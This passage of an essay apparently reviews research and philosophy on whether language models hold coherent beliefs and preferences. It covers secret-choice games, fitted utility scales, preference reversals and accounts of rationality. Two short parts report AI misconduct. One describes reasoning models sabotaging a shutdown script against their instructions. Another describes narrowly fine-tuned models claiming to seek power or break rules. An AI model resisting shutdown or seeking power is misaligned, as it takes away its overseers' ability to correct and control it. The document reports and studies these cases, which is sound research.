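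In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. If the character is the agent, a villain's lies in a story do not contradict what the assistant says outside the story. But if the assistant is the same character in different chats, its statements in all of them may count when judging its consistency. Characters can be hard to count, because some fine-tuned models give several identities.

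The Barcelona statements conflict if the agent is the weights or the conversation. If the agent is a character, someone could argue that they don't conflict, because a knowledgeable assistant made the first and the model had changed into an agreeable friend by the second. But this defence fails when the model affirms both statements in one reply, because a single character is then asserting both.

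The argument about rational agency is about revision, so the best candidate for the agent is the system within a single conversation. There, it can compare two of its statements and withdraw one, and experiments can test whether it does. The weights do not change while people use the model, so if they were the agent, it would trivially never revise itself. For a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is reliable, however, all the chats matter.

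### Keeping to a secret choice

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a model answering the questions need not have settled on an object. It can give answers that fit its earlier ones and name an object only at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object.

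*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to a secret choice. The researchers gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten named things, and told it to choose one. A second model then asked it questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that this question and its answer never entered the original conversation. The main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Seed-1.6, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

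In nearly every game, the model changed its choice at least once. GPT-4o changed its number on 43 per cent of turns and the thing it named on 23 per cent, but its answers to the other player never contradicted each other. For example, if the list contains 12 and 38, a model that has said its number is even and below 40 can switch from one to the other without contradicting any of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number on every turn, also without contradicting itself. DeepSeek-v3.1 gave contradictory answers in 81 per cent of the number games. When it could reason first, this fell to 29 per cent, but it changed its number more often, on 54 per cent of turns instead of 38. The exact figures are uncertain because many games shared their opening turns.

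These results count as contradictions if the agent is the weights, since the same weights produced several answers about what the model had chosen. They do not if the agent is a conversation, because each copy is a separate continuation and none contains two answers. A character who says it has chosen a number when it has not is being untruthful, but not inconsistent.

Broome's requirement would apply only if the model had formed an intention to keep to one object. A simpler explanation is that the text contained no record of a choice, so each copy had to work out an answer afresh. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the choice shifts unless the text includes it. People who play the game keep that record in memory, and a player who has forgotten the object may also have to choose a new one that fits the answers so far.

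Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on the number game. When the training penalised the model for departing from its first choice, it changed its number on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent, but it still contradicted itself in every game. When they trained it on recorded answers to the question about its choice, it contradicted itself in only 14 per cent of games but still changed its number on 32 per cent of turns. A system can therefore give consistent answers without having a lasting choice, and making its choice more stable does not by itself make its answers consistent.

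## How consistent language models' answers and preferences are

If a model names a different secret number every time someone asks, it may never have settled on one, so it may have no conflicting attitudes. Other variation in models' answers is just as open to interpretation. Suppose we ask a chatbot in twenty separate chats whether a family should buy a certain house, and it answers "yes" twelve times and "no" eight times. This split has at least four possible explanations.

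- *Noise.* The model usually reaches one answer, but the random choice of tokens sometimes leads to a slip, such as an error in adding up the mortgage payments.
- *Indifference.* The model has no view either way and picks an answer only because we asked for one.
- *Ambiguity.* The question has several reasonable readings. The model answers "yes" when it takes the question to be about the neighbourhood and "no" when it takes it to be about the price.
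- *Real conflict.* The model reads the question in the same way each time and makes no slip, but it takes positions that cannot both be right.

Only real conflict directly supports the premise that language models fail to keep their attitudes coherent, and only if the twenty chats belong to one agent.

Ambiguous instructions can make a model appear to be trying to preserve itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which reasoning models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow it. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

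### Fitting a utility scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences are consistent with one another. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required each model to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

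They then looked for a scale of utility that would reproduce these choices. Because a model does not always choose the same way, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, property rights for AIs have 0.4, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the parrot 73 per cent of the time.

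The fitted scale predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

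These results are good evidence of transitivity within a fixed list, but much weaker evidence of completeness, which Mazeika and colleagues measure by how decisively a model chooses. Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also have to pick one if "A" and "B" were the only replies allowed, even if she preferred neither. Some of the models' choices were plainly arbitrary. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders brings these choices close to an even split, so the bias has little effect on the fitted utilities.

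### Adding a neutral option

*Utility Engineering* examined how language models value human lives in different countries. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve to the answers for that country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

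In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice was partly responsible. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, using every pair from the same 11 countries. When the model had four replies to choose from, ranging from strongly preferring the first person to strongly preferring the second, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth reply, "No preference", the model chose it every time.

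The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o was indifferent, and some weak association determined its answer when it had to choose. But it may instead have learned to give the impartial answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. The experiment covered only one model and one topic, so its results do not explain why a utility scale fits choices among 500 outcomes.

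It also compared only one life with one life, whereas the ratio of ten to one depends on comparisons between different numbers of lives. Even so, a slight preference for one country could produce such a ratio if the model's utilities rise only slightly with the number of lives. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries. Going from one life to ten adds only 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the utility. If *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life is worth ten American lives. That difference is small compared with the range of fitted utilities in the study, which ran from about −3 to 3.

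Khan and colleagues also gave five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's wording instead of its number, often changed the replies by more than the typical difference between countries. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so sampling explains little of this. A model with a firm opinion should be able to express it in either format.

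Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors or changed the labels of the options. Both findings can be true, because a ranking of outcomes as different as saving a child and receiving a parrot can be stable overall even if many choices between closely ranked options depend on the format.

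### Improving one of the options

A scale that fits one list of choices may fail when the options change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. An outcome about owning a generator might run in seven steps from a very poor generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. The researchers then had models compare every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

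Suppose one fixed statement is "You win a weekend in Paris", and a model chooses the generator over the weekend at these rates, from the worst generator to the best:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

This curve passes the test because it never falls. If the fifth number were 0.45, the curve would fail, since the model would choose an improved generator less often than the original. The test is strict because the difference between 0.50 and 0.45 is a single choice out of 20. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

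When models compared two steps directly, they nearly always chose the better one. GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time with reasoning turned off, but only 41.3 per cent of its curves passed. Where a curve falls, the model may choose the original generator over Paris, Paris over the better generator, and the better generator over the original. These choices form a circle like the job candidate's. Reasoning before answering usually helped:

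| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off (%) | Curves that pass, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger standard version with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent than the larger models, but they did not test this.

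These scores are compatible with the finding that fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular. A curve contains 21 pairs of steps, any of which may be in the wrong order, and neighbouring steps differ only slightly by design. Most curves did rise overall. A flat curve also passes the test, so a model that chose Paris every time would get a perfect score for that curve. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but unusually flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any model. Its score may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements.

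The models again had no neutral option, which is a more basic problem. A model with a preferential gap between the generator and Paris would have to pick arbitrarily, and its picks could register as a reversal. The results are good evidence that no single utility scale explains all of a model's choices, but some of the reversals may reflect missing preferences rather than conflicting ones.

### Why a more accurate model can score as more incoherent

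Factual questions have right answers, so researchers can tell whether a model is consistently wrong or erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. They divided each model's error into *bias*, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance*, the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the total error (bias squared plus variance).

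Suppose two models each answer a question ten times. The strong model is right nine times. The weak model is right twice and gives the same wrong answer eight times. If we record each reply as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the other, and square the distances, we get these results:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 1.60 |
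| Error-incoherence | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The strong model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is much higher because nearly all of its error comes from that variation. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have lower error and higher error-incoherence. They want to know whether future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. Error-incoherence suits that purpose, but it does not measure how often a model disagrees with itself.

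They found that as Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Graham and colleagues argue that the ratio alone could produce such a rise. The main version of the ratio uses logarithms, which makes the effect stronger than in the table. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented answers to a three-option question. A set of nine answers with eight correct scored 1.000, the maximum. A set with each option chosen three times scored 0.940, and a set with the same wrong answer eight times scored 0.125.

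The logarithmic version uses an average that puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and the remaining error counts as variance. A question that a weak model always gets wrong in the same way adds to its total error but not to its variance, which lowers the ratio of variance to total error. A larger model that gets that question right can therefore have a higher ratio even if its answers vary less.

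Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for three families of open models with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest on the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions. The largest models' answers were therefore more consistent, although in two of the families a greater share of their error was erratic. The rate of disagreement is more relevant to the argument about rational agency than the share of error that is erratic, because two answers conflict whether or not one of them is right.

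The objection is weaker against another of Hägele and colleagues' findings, that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. For each question, they divided each model's answers into those with longer and those with shorter reasoning. The longer group had a higher ratio but about the same accuracy, so its answers must have varied more. The extra variation may be noise that builds up over many steps. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but averaging cannot correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

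### Questions with fewer excuses for varying

Graham and colleagues also designed a test to exclude ambiguity and indifference as far as possible. They wrote 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Models answered in free text, so a model with no preference could answer that it had none. They asked each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

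The score for a question is the *entropy* of the groups,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. The unit is the *nat*. Twenty compatible answers score 0, a split of 19 to 1 scores 0.20, and an even split between two positions scores 0.69.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get this score if it gave one stray answer in twenty on 30 per cent of the questions and never contradicted itself on the rest. This is strong evidence that language models do not contradict themselves everywhere. It does not show that they are coherent in general, because the researchers chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers train chatbots on many questions of this kind.

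Models given narrow further training were much less consistent. Researchers build such models to study how AI systems might become dangerous. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on code with undisclosed security flaws. It scored 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. When they asked about goals its developers had not intended, it said in one answer that it sought power for itself and in another that it broke rules to make the world better.

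Some of this inconsistency may come from a loss of ability, since the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94 to 78 per cent. But a model trained on harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography lost no accuracy and was still inconsistent. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?", which looks more like a habit of mentioning Hitler than a belief about itself. By Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, it would be hard to attribute a stable self-image to either model. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency in models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, though the researchers ran only a few trials.

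In a smaller test, models answered 20 factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. Each question was put in three ways, sometimes with a tip, a threat or flattery added. Every leading model kept the same position across the versions on at least 17 of the questions. Answers to clear factual questions thus seem to depend much less on presentation than answers to the survey questions Khan and colleagues used.

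### Whether models apply moral principles consistently

A model can contradict its own principles even when a moral question has no agreed answer. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four dilemmas. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shops. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to virtues, and gave them to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into *modal logic*, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then looked for conflicts between answers based on the same kind of principle.

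The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. The highest rate comes from the dementia case with prompts about duty, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the dilemmas and kinds of principle, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the dementia case, one prompt asks whether lying to the mother is right, and another asks whether telling her the truth is right. Llama answered that the first depends on motives and consequences, and the second on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the two formulas did not fully match, but the prompts ask different questions, so both answers could be true.

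In another case, Llama's output described giving money to small libraries as "morally justifiable", and elsewhere said that favouring busy ones might be justifiable too. The translation turned the first remark into a strict obligation, so the second contradicted it. In the original wording, both policies could be permissible. The study is therefore better evidence that small models change their emphasis with the framing of a question than that they hold contradictory principles.

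These six studies measured how often models' answers fit together. None tested whether a model would repair a conflict after being shown its own conflicting answers. Ajayi and colleagues' material would suit such a test, which would be much like the one Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people. An experimenter could show GPT-5.4 that it had chosen the original generator over Paris, Paris over the better generator, and the better generator over the original. If it changed one choice and kept to the change when the experimenter reworded the options, that would be evidence of repair. If it replied that it had never had a preference between the generators and Paris, the circle would turn out to be a gap in its preferences. It would resemble the imagined model, which stands by both statements about Barcelona, only if it insisted that all three choices were firm preferences.

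## Whether consistency is necessary or one virtue among several

A model would be incoherent if it affirmed that three circular choices were all firm preferences, or that both of its statements about Barcelona were true. How much this would count against its rationality depends on whether rationality consists in coherence or in something else that coherence usually accompanies.

Victor believes that the moon landings were staged, and none of his beliefs conflict. When someone shows him a moon rock, he concludes that NASA pays the geologists who vouch for it. When someone points out that the Soviet Union never disputed the landings, he concludes that the two governments had a secret deal. His credences obey the laws of probability, and he updates them by Bayes' rule, but he started out almost certain of a vast conspiracy.

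Dr Lind, a well-informed doctor, read in a patient's notes a year ago that he is allergic to penicillin, and she still believes it. Last week she glanced at a form on which he had ticked "no allergies", and she believes that too. She has never considered the two beliefs together. If a pharmacist pointed out the conflict, she would ring the patient at once.

### Rationality as a coherent mind

Most of us would call Lind more rational than Victor. Broome's *Reasons and rationality* treats rationality as a coherent state of mind, which people have to some degree. By this standard, though, Victor is more rational, because Lind has contradictory beliefs, and anyone who does is "not fully rational".

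Broome's main argument is that rationality depends only on the mind. Suppose a man insures his house without reading a clause that excludes cedar-shingle roofs like his. He never makes a claim, so he never finds out. His mind is exactly as it would have been without the clause, so he is equally rational either way. But he had reason to insure his house, and because of the clause he failed to do so. Broome concludes that being rational cannot be the same as doing what one has reason to do. On this view, Victor's failure to believe what he has reason to believe is not a failure of rationality.

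This dispute may be partly about the meaning of "rational". Broome points out that for about two hundred years after its first recorded use in 1398, the word meant only "having the faculty of reason". It later came to describe also the coherent state of mind that this faculty can produce. A system that could never revise its attitudes would seem to lack part of the faculty, which is a reason to call it arational. A system that has the ability but leaves a conflict unresolved falls short only of the coherent state, as Lind does.

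If rationality consists in meeting requirements of coherence, we need to know what those requirements are. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2022) counts at least 25 that philosophers have proposed, and quotes Broome's admission that he has no general method for identifying them.

The requirements may also conflict. Heinzelmann discusses two of them. *Enkrasia* requires people to intend to do what they judge they ought to do and can do, and *Persistence of Intention* requires them, other things being equal, to keep their intentions over time. Suppose the dieter who resolved at lunchtime to skip dessert judges at dinner, without recalling his resolution, that he ought to eat the tart his host has baked. *Enkrasia* favours intending to eat it, while *Persistence of Intention* favours still intending not to. He could resolve the conflict by dropping his new judgement,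 but he has no good reason to do so. Broome could add that a new judgement cancels an old intention. But the natural justification for that exception is that the dieter now sees a reason he had not considered, and Heinzelmann thinks an account based on available reasons handles such cases better.

Coherent self-revision can make a person less rational. *Coherence Without Rationality, Rationality Without Coherence* (Verdejo, 2017) gives the example of an employee who has correctly concluded that she ought to ask for a pay rise but cannot find the courage. If she decides for that reason alone that she need not ask, her attitudes become coherent again, but she has reasoned worse than if she had left the conflict unresolved. Broome has a separate rule against basing a judgement on the lack of an intention. Verdejo replies that needing such a rule shows that coherence is not enough for rationality.

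### Coherence as a by-product of good reasons

In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Niko Kolodny calls the idea that there are requirements of coherence as such the "Myth of Formal Coherence". A woman who believes only what her evidence supports will not believe both that it is raining and that it is not, because no evidence is good enough for both. She needs no further rule against contradicting herself. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have developed similar views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiesewetter holds that attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them must lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. Similarly, if two clocks in a room show different times, we know that at least one is wrong without knowing the time.

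Kiesewetter and Lord count only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. The man with the cedar roof had no evidence of a problem with his policy, so he responded well to his reasons. Lind has at least one badly supported belief, but Victor has hundreds, so she is much more rational than he is. This approach also explains why the author in the preface paradox seems reasonable: she has good evidence for each of her beliefs.

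On this view, the Barcelona model's fault is that it believes something its evidence counts against. It would still have this fault if it became consistent by giving up its belief about Madrid. A system that always followed its evidence would never need to notice and repair conflicts between its beliefs.

The main objection is that attitudes can clash even when a person's reasons permit each of them. Suppose the woman who needs her bike to go shopping has equally good reasons to stay at home. Her reasons permit her to intend to go, to believe she needs the bike, and to have no intention of getting on it. Yet if all three are true of her at once, she is incoherent.

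Kolodny and Lord suggest that once she intends to go, she has a stronger reason to get on the bike, so she is no longer permitted to leave it. But intentions might then create reasons too easily, so that planning a burglary would give a man a reason to buy a crowbar. Kiesewetter argues instead that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are likely to waste time and effort, for example by writing a shopping list they will never use.

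Broome's version of the objection is harder to answer in this way. Suppose your reasons for and against going to Paris are balanced, and you intend both to go and not to go. Having both intentions might be useful, because you would prepare for both outcomes. Kolodny accepts that you need not be irrational in this case, a response Broome calls "a desperate expedient".

The objection is stronger for intentions than for beliefs. People often have several acceptable plans, but evidence rarely permits both a belief and its denial. Evidence may allow a little leeway in credences, as in Staffel's example of 0.61 and 0.40, but some philosophers deny that the same evidence can permit different exact credences. The appeal to evidence seems to explain everything that is wrong with a plain contradiction about a capital city.

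### Coherence as a separate demand

Worsnip holds that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and that neither reduces to the other. On this view, Victor does better at structural rationality and Lind at substantive rationality. The two demands rarely conflict, though. Structural rationality requires Lind to give up one of her two beliefs, and once she has rung the patient, her evidence will show which.

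Suppose Victor comes to accept that the moon rocks are genuine. This new belief conflicts with much of what he still believes, and he may take months to work out the consequences. In the meantime he responds better to the evidence than before but is less coherent. If coherence were the only standard of rationality, he would count as less rational than before, even though he is closer to the truth.

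Kolodny also objects that good deliberation doesn't involve thinking about coherence. When Lind wonders whether her patient is allergic, she should think about notes, forms and blood tests, not about whether her beliefs fit together. Worsnip replies, as Daoust explains, that we should treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when we deliberate. Lind would not list "he is allergic and he is not" among the possibilities to investigate. If Worsnip is right, the model that answers "both" has failed before weighing any evidence.

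Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that coherence requires more than the absence of conflict. Unrelated beliefs about tides, cheese and the Norman Conquest do not conflict, but they do not support one another. Victor's beliefs about the moon support one another, so he remains coherent in this stronger sense. A chatbot that avoided contradictions by making only vague or unconnected remarks would not be coherent in this sense.

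### What a contradiction reveals about the thinker

In *Coherence as Competence*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) doubts that any list of requirements captures what bothers us about incoherence. In one example, Ace believes both a claim and its negation, but has no way of knowing that he believes the negation. He breaks the ban on contradictory beliefs but doesn't seem blatantly irrational. In another, Al believes that the *New York Times* has reported something and that there is no reason to distrust the report, yet he does not believe what it reported. He breaks none of the usual requirements but does seem irrational.

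Lasonen-Aarnio's alternative starts from a job interview in which a candidate for lifeguard is put in a simulation so realistic that he takes it for a real pool. He sees a swimmer showing the classic signs of drowning and does nothing. Afterwards he points out, correctly, that nobody was in danger. We still should not hire him, because no human lifeguard could be disposed to ignore realistic simulations while responding to real emergencies. Similarly, a person who believes she ought to do something but does not intend to do it may be lucky, because her belief may be false. But she has shown a disposition that would also make her ignore the belief if it were true.

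To compare Victor and Lind, we have to ask how their ways of thinking would work in other cases. Victor treats all contrary evidence as proof of a wider plot, a habit that would protect almost any false belief. Lind accepts notes and forms without always checking them against her memory. This is a weakness in a doctor, but it leads to far fewer mistakes than Victor's habit does.

The Barcelona model does badly on this test. The fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain is an obvious reason not to believe that Barcelona is, and a system that ignores such a reason with both statements in front of it will probably ignore others. However, the test depends on which dispositions are feasible, and Lasonen-Aarnio means feasible for beings like us. Engineers might be able to give a machine dispositions that no person could have, such as responding to real emergencies but not to simulated ones. One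 odd reply from a machine is therefore weaker evidence about its other behaviour than the same reply from a person would be.

Symons, in *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency*, also looks at dispositions, but treats one as a virtue in its own right. For Symons, a consistent person tends to correct herself so that her beliefs, statements, preferences and actions become more consistent. She may still have inconsistencies. For example, she might reasonably decide not to check whether all her old social media posts agree, or break a promise to her children in order to keep them safe.

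By this definition, Lind's readiness to ring the patient shows that she is open-minded. Victor is consistent but not open-minded. Symons agrees with Emerson that refusing to change one's mind in order to stay consistent is "foolish consistency". A system that cannot correct itself lacks open-mindedness, but someone who lacks a virtue, such as a coward, is still an agent.

### Whether incoherence costs anything

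Psychologists have a similar dispute about how to judge decisions. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, explains Kenneth Hammond's view that how competent we judge people to be depends on whether we test for *coherence*, the fit among their judgements, or *correspondence*, the fit between their judgements and the world.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives a real case that resembles Victor's. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that it does, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does not, is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9 per cent. But the first person's beliefs are far more dangerous. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led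 to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

They also searched for evidence that incoherence harms people. Among 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books, they found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, such as choosing one bet but putting a higher price on another, only four tested whether people lost money as a result. They then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples and received ten studies. One new study among these deserved a closer look, but its participants had made bets that broke the laws of probability only with imaginary money.

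Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that inconsistency is harmful does not show that it is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. People also don't record the small losses from double-booking or buying the same thing twice.

The four studies that did look for losses are more informative. In one, 33 per cent of choices were reversals at first. When the experimenters repeatedly exploited these reversals, the rate halved after three rounds and fell below 5 per cent after nine. In another, a group that started with 55 reversals made only one after three exploitative trades. In a third, reversals did not become rarer, but each cost 39 per cent less on average.

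These results show that incoherence need not be costly to people who can correct it, so they support Symons's virtue more than they show that coherence is unimportant. A system that could not learn from such trades would lack this protection.

There is also some evidence that consistency and accuracy can be unrelated. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, to estimate several probabilities about prostate cancer screening. According to Arkes and colleagues, the consistency of the estimates had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the study covered only one group and one topic, and a person may give consistent estimates simply by being good at arithmetic.

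### Intransitive choices that may serve the chooser

A decision method that produces circular choices can be better than one that never does. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of buying one of three cars.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car never chooses in a circle, but ends up with a car rated one star for safety. A more sensible buyer takes the safer car unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. She picks A over B and B over C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But she picks C over A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. Her rule leads her to choose in a circle, but it is generally better than always taking the cheaper car.

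She could do better still by deciding that each star is worth $500. Subtracting the value of each car's stars from its price gives $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C, so A is the best value and her preferences no longer form a circle. Coherence and good decisions conflict here only because she is saving effort. The extra effort is tiny with three cars and two features, but it may not be worthwhile with forty cars and a dozen features.

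Animals may face similar choices with more at stake. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit each period, and dies if it runs out. Each period, it looks for food in one of two patches, where it finds either two units or nothing. Patch A gives a 50 per cent chance of food and no danger. B gives a 55 per cent chance and C a 75 per cent chance, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from a predator. If the animal has between 15 and 38 units stored, its best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

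The pattern makes sense if the animal will go on facing the same pair of patches. On average, A only replaces the energy the animal uses, while B gives a net gain of 0.1 units per period and C gives 0.5. If the alternative to A is B, recovery is slow, so the animal should start building up its store early. If the alternative is C, the animal can stay safely at A until its store is low and then recover quickly.

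A defender of transitivity can reply that feeding at A with C in reserve is a different option from feeding at A with only B in reserve. Caring about this difference is clearly reasonable, so the animal passes Gustafsson's test for telling outcomes apart. The model is therefore not a clear case of beneficial incoherence. It does support Sen's point about the last apple, which Arkes and colleagues extend to the chooser's state and surroundings.

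### The best program for a limited machine

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfect rationality of economic theory with behaviour suited to the information and computing power that organisms really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces a wide range of theories to this proposal. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality applies the same idea to the design of machines. A program *l*\* is bounded optimal for a machine *M* in a set of environments *E* if

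*V*(*l*\*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) for every program *l* that *M* can run,

where *V* is the expected value of the results. The definition does not mention coherence, so a bounded optimal program needs only as much of it as improves the results.

Suppose a delivery robot can make 20 deliveries a day, worth £10 each, and contradictory addresses in its records cost an average of £3 a day. If it never checks its records, it earns £197 a day. If it checks all of them every morning, it avoids the errors but loses time for two deliveries, and earns £180. If it checks only the addresses on that day's list, it avoids the errors and loses time worth £1, so it earns £199. The third program is the best of the three, even though it leaves thousands of conflicting records unrevised.

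A robot facing different trade-offs might do best without any checks. Bounded optimality therefore gives an agent a reason to revise itself only when doing so improves its overall performance. The standard is also hard to apply, because we would have to compare a program with every other program the machine could run, and nobody can do that for a large language model.

### Agents that undo their own work

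There must be some limit to how incoherent a successful agent can be. If the robot believed both that a parcel belonged at the depot and that it belonged at the customer's house, and acted on each belief in turn, it would carry the parcel back and forth all day. An agent that always did this could not succeed at anything. Symons likewise argues that any organism has to behave in ways that do not frustrate its own behaviour.

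The argument seems right, but it requires coherence only among the attitudes that guide a task while it is under way. Lind's two beliefs don't interfere with her work until she prescribes penicillin. The car buyer's rule would undo her work only if she kept trading one car for another. Even the foraging animal keeps what it has eaten when it changes patches.

The argument does not always require self-revision either. Symons notes that simple organisms die out if they cannot behave in the ways they need to. The survivors may behave consistently without ever having corrected a conflict, because natural selection removed the others. Self-revision matters more for agents that form many new beliefs and goals, since nobody can remove every possible conflict in advance.

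Markets are Symons's main example. A man with circular preferences can still buy and sell today, but if he never corrects them when trading exposes them, he may eventually lose his money and drop out. Symons therefore treats the disposition to correct oneself as necessary for lasting participation in a market, but not for each purchase. The evidence that Arkes and colleagues collected suggests that people seldom come close to losing their money this way.

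### A threshold, a dimension or a value to trade

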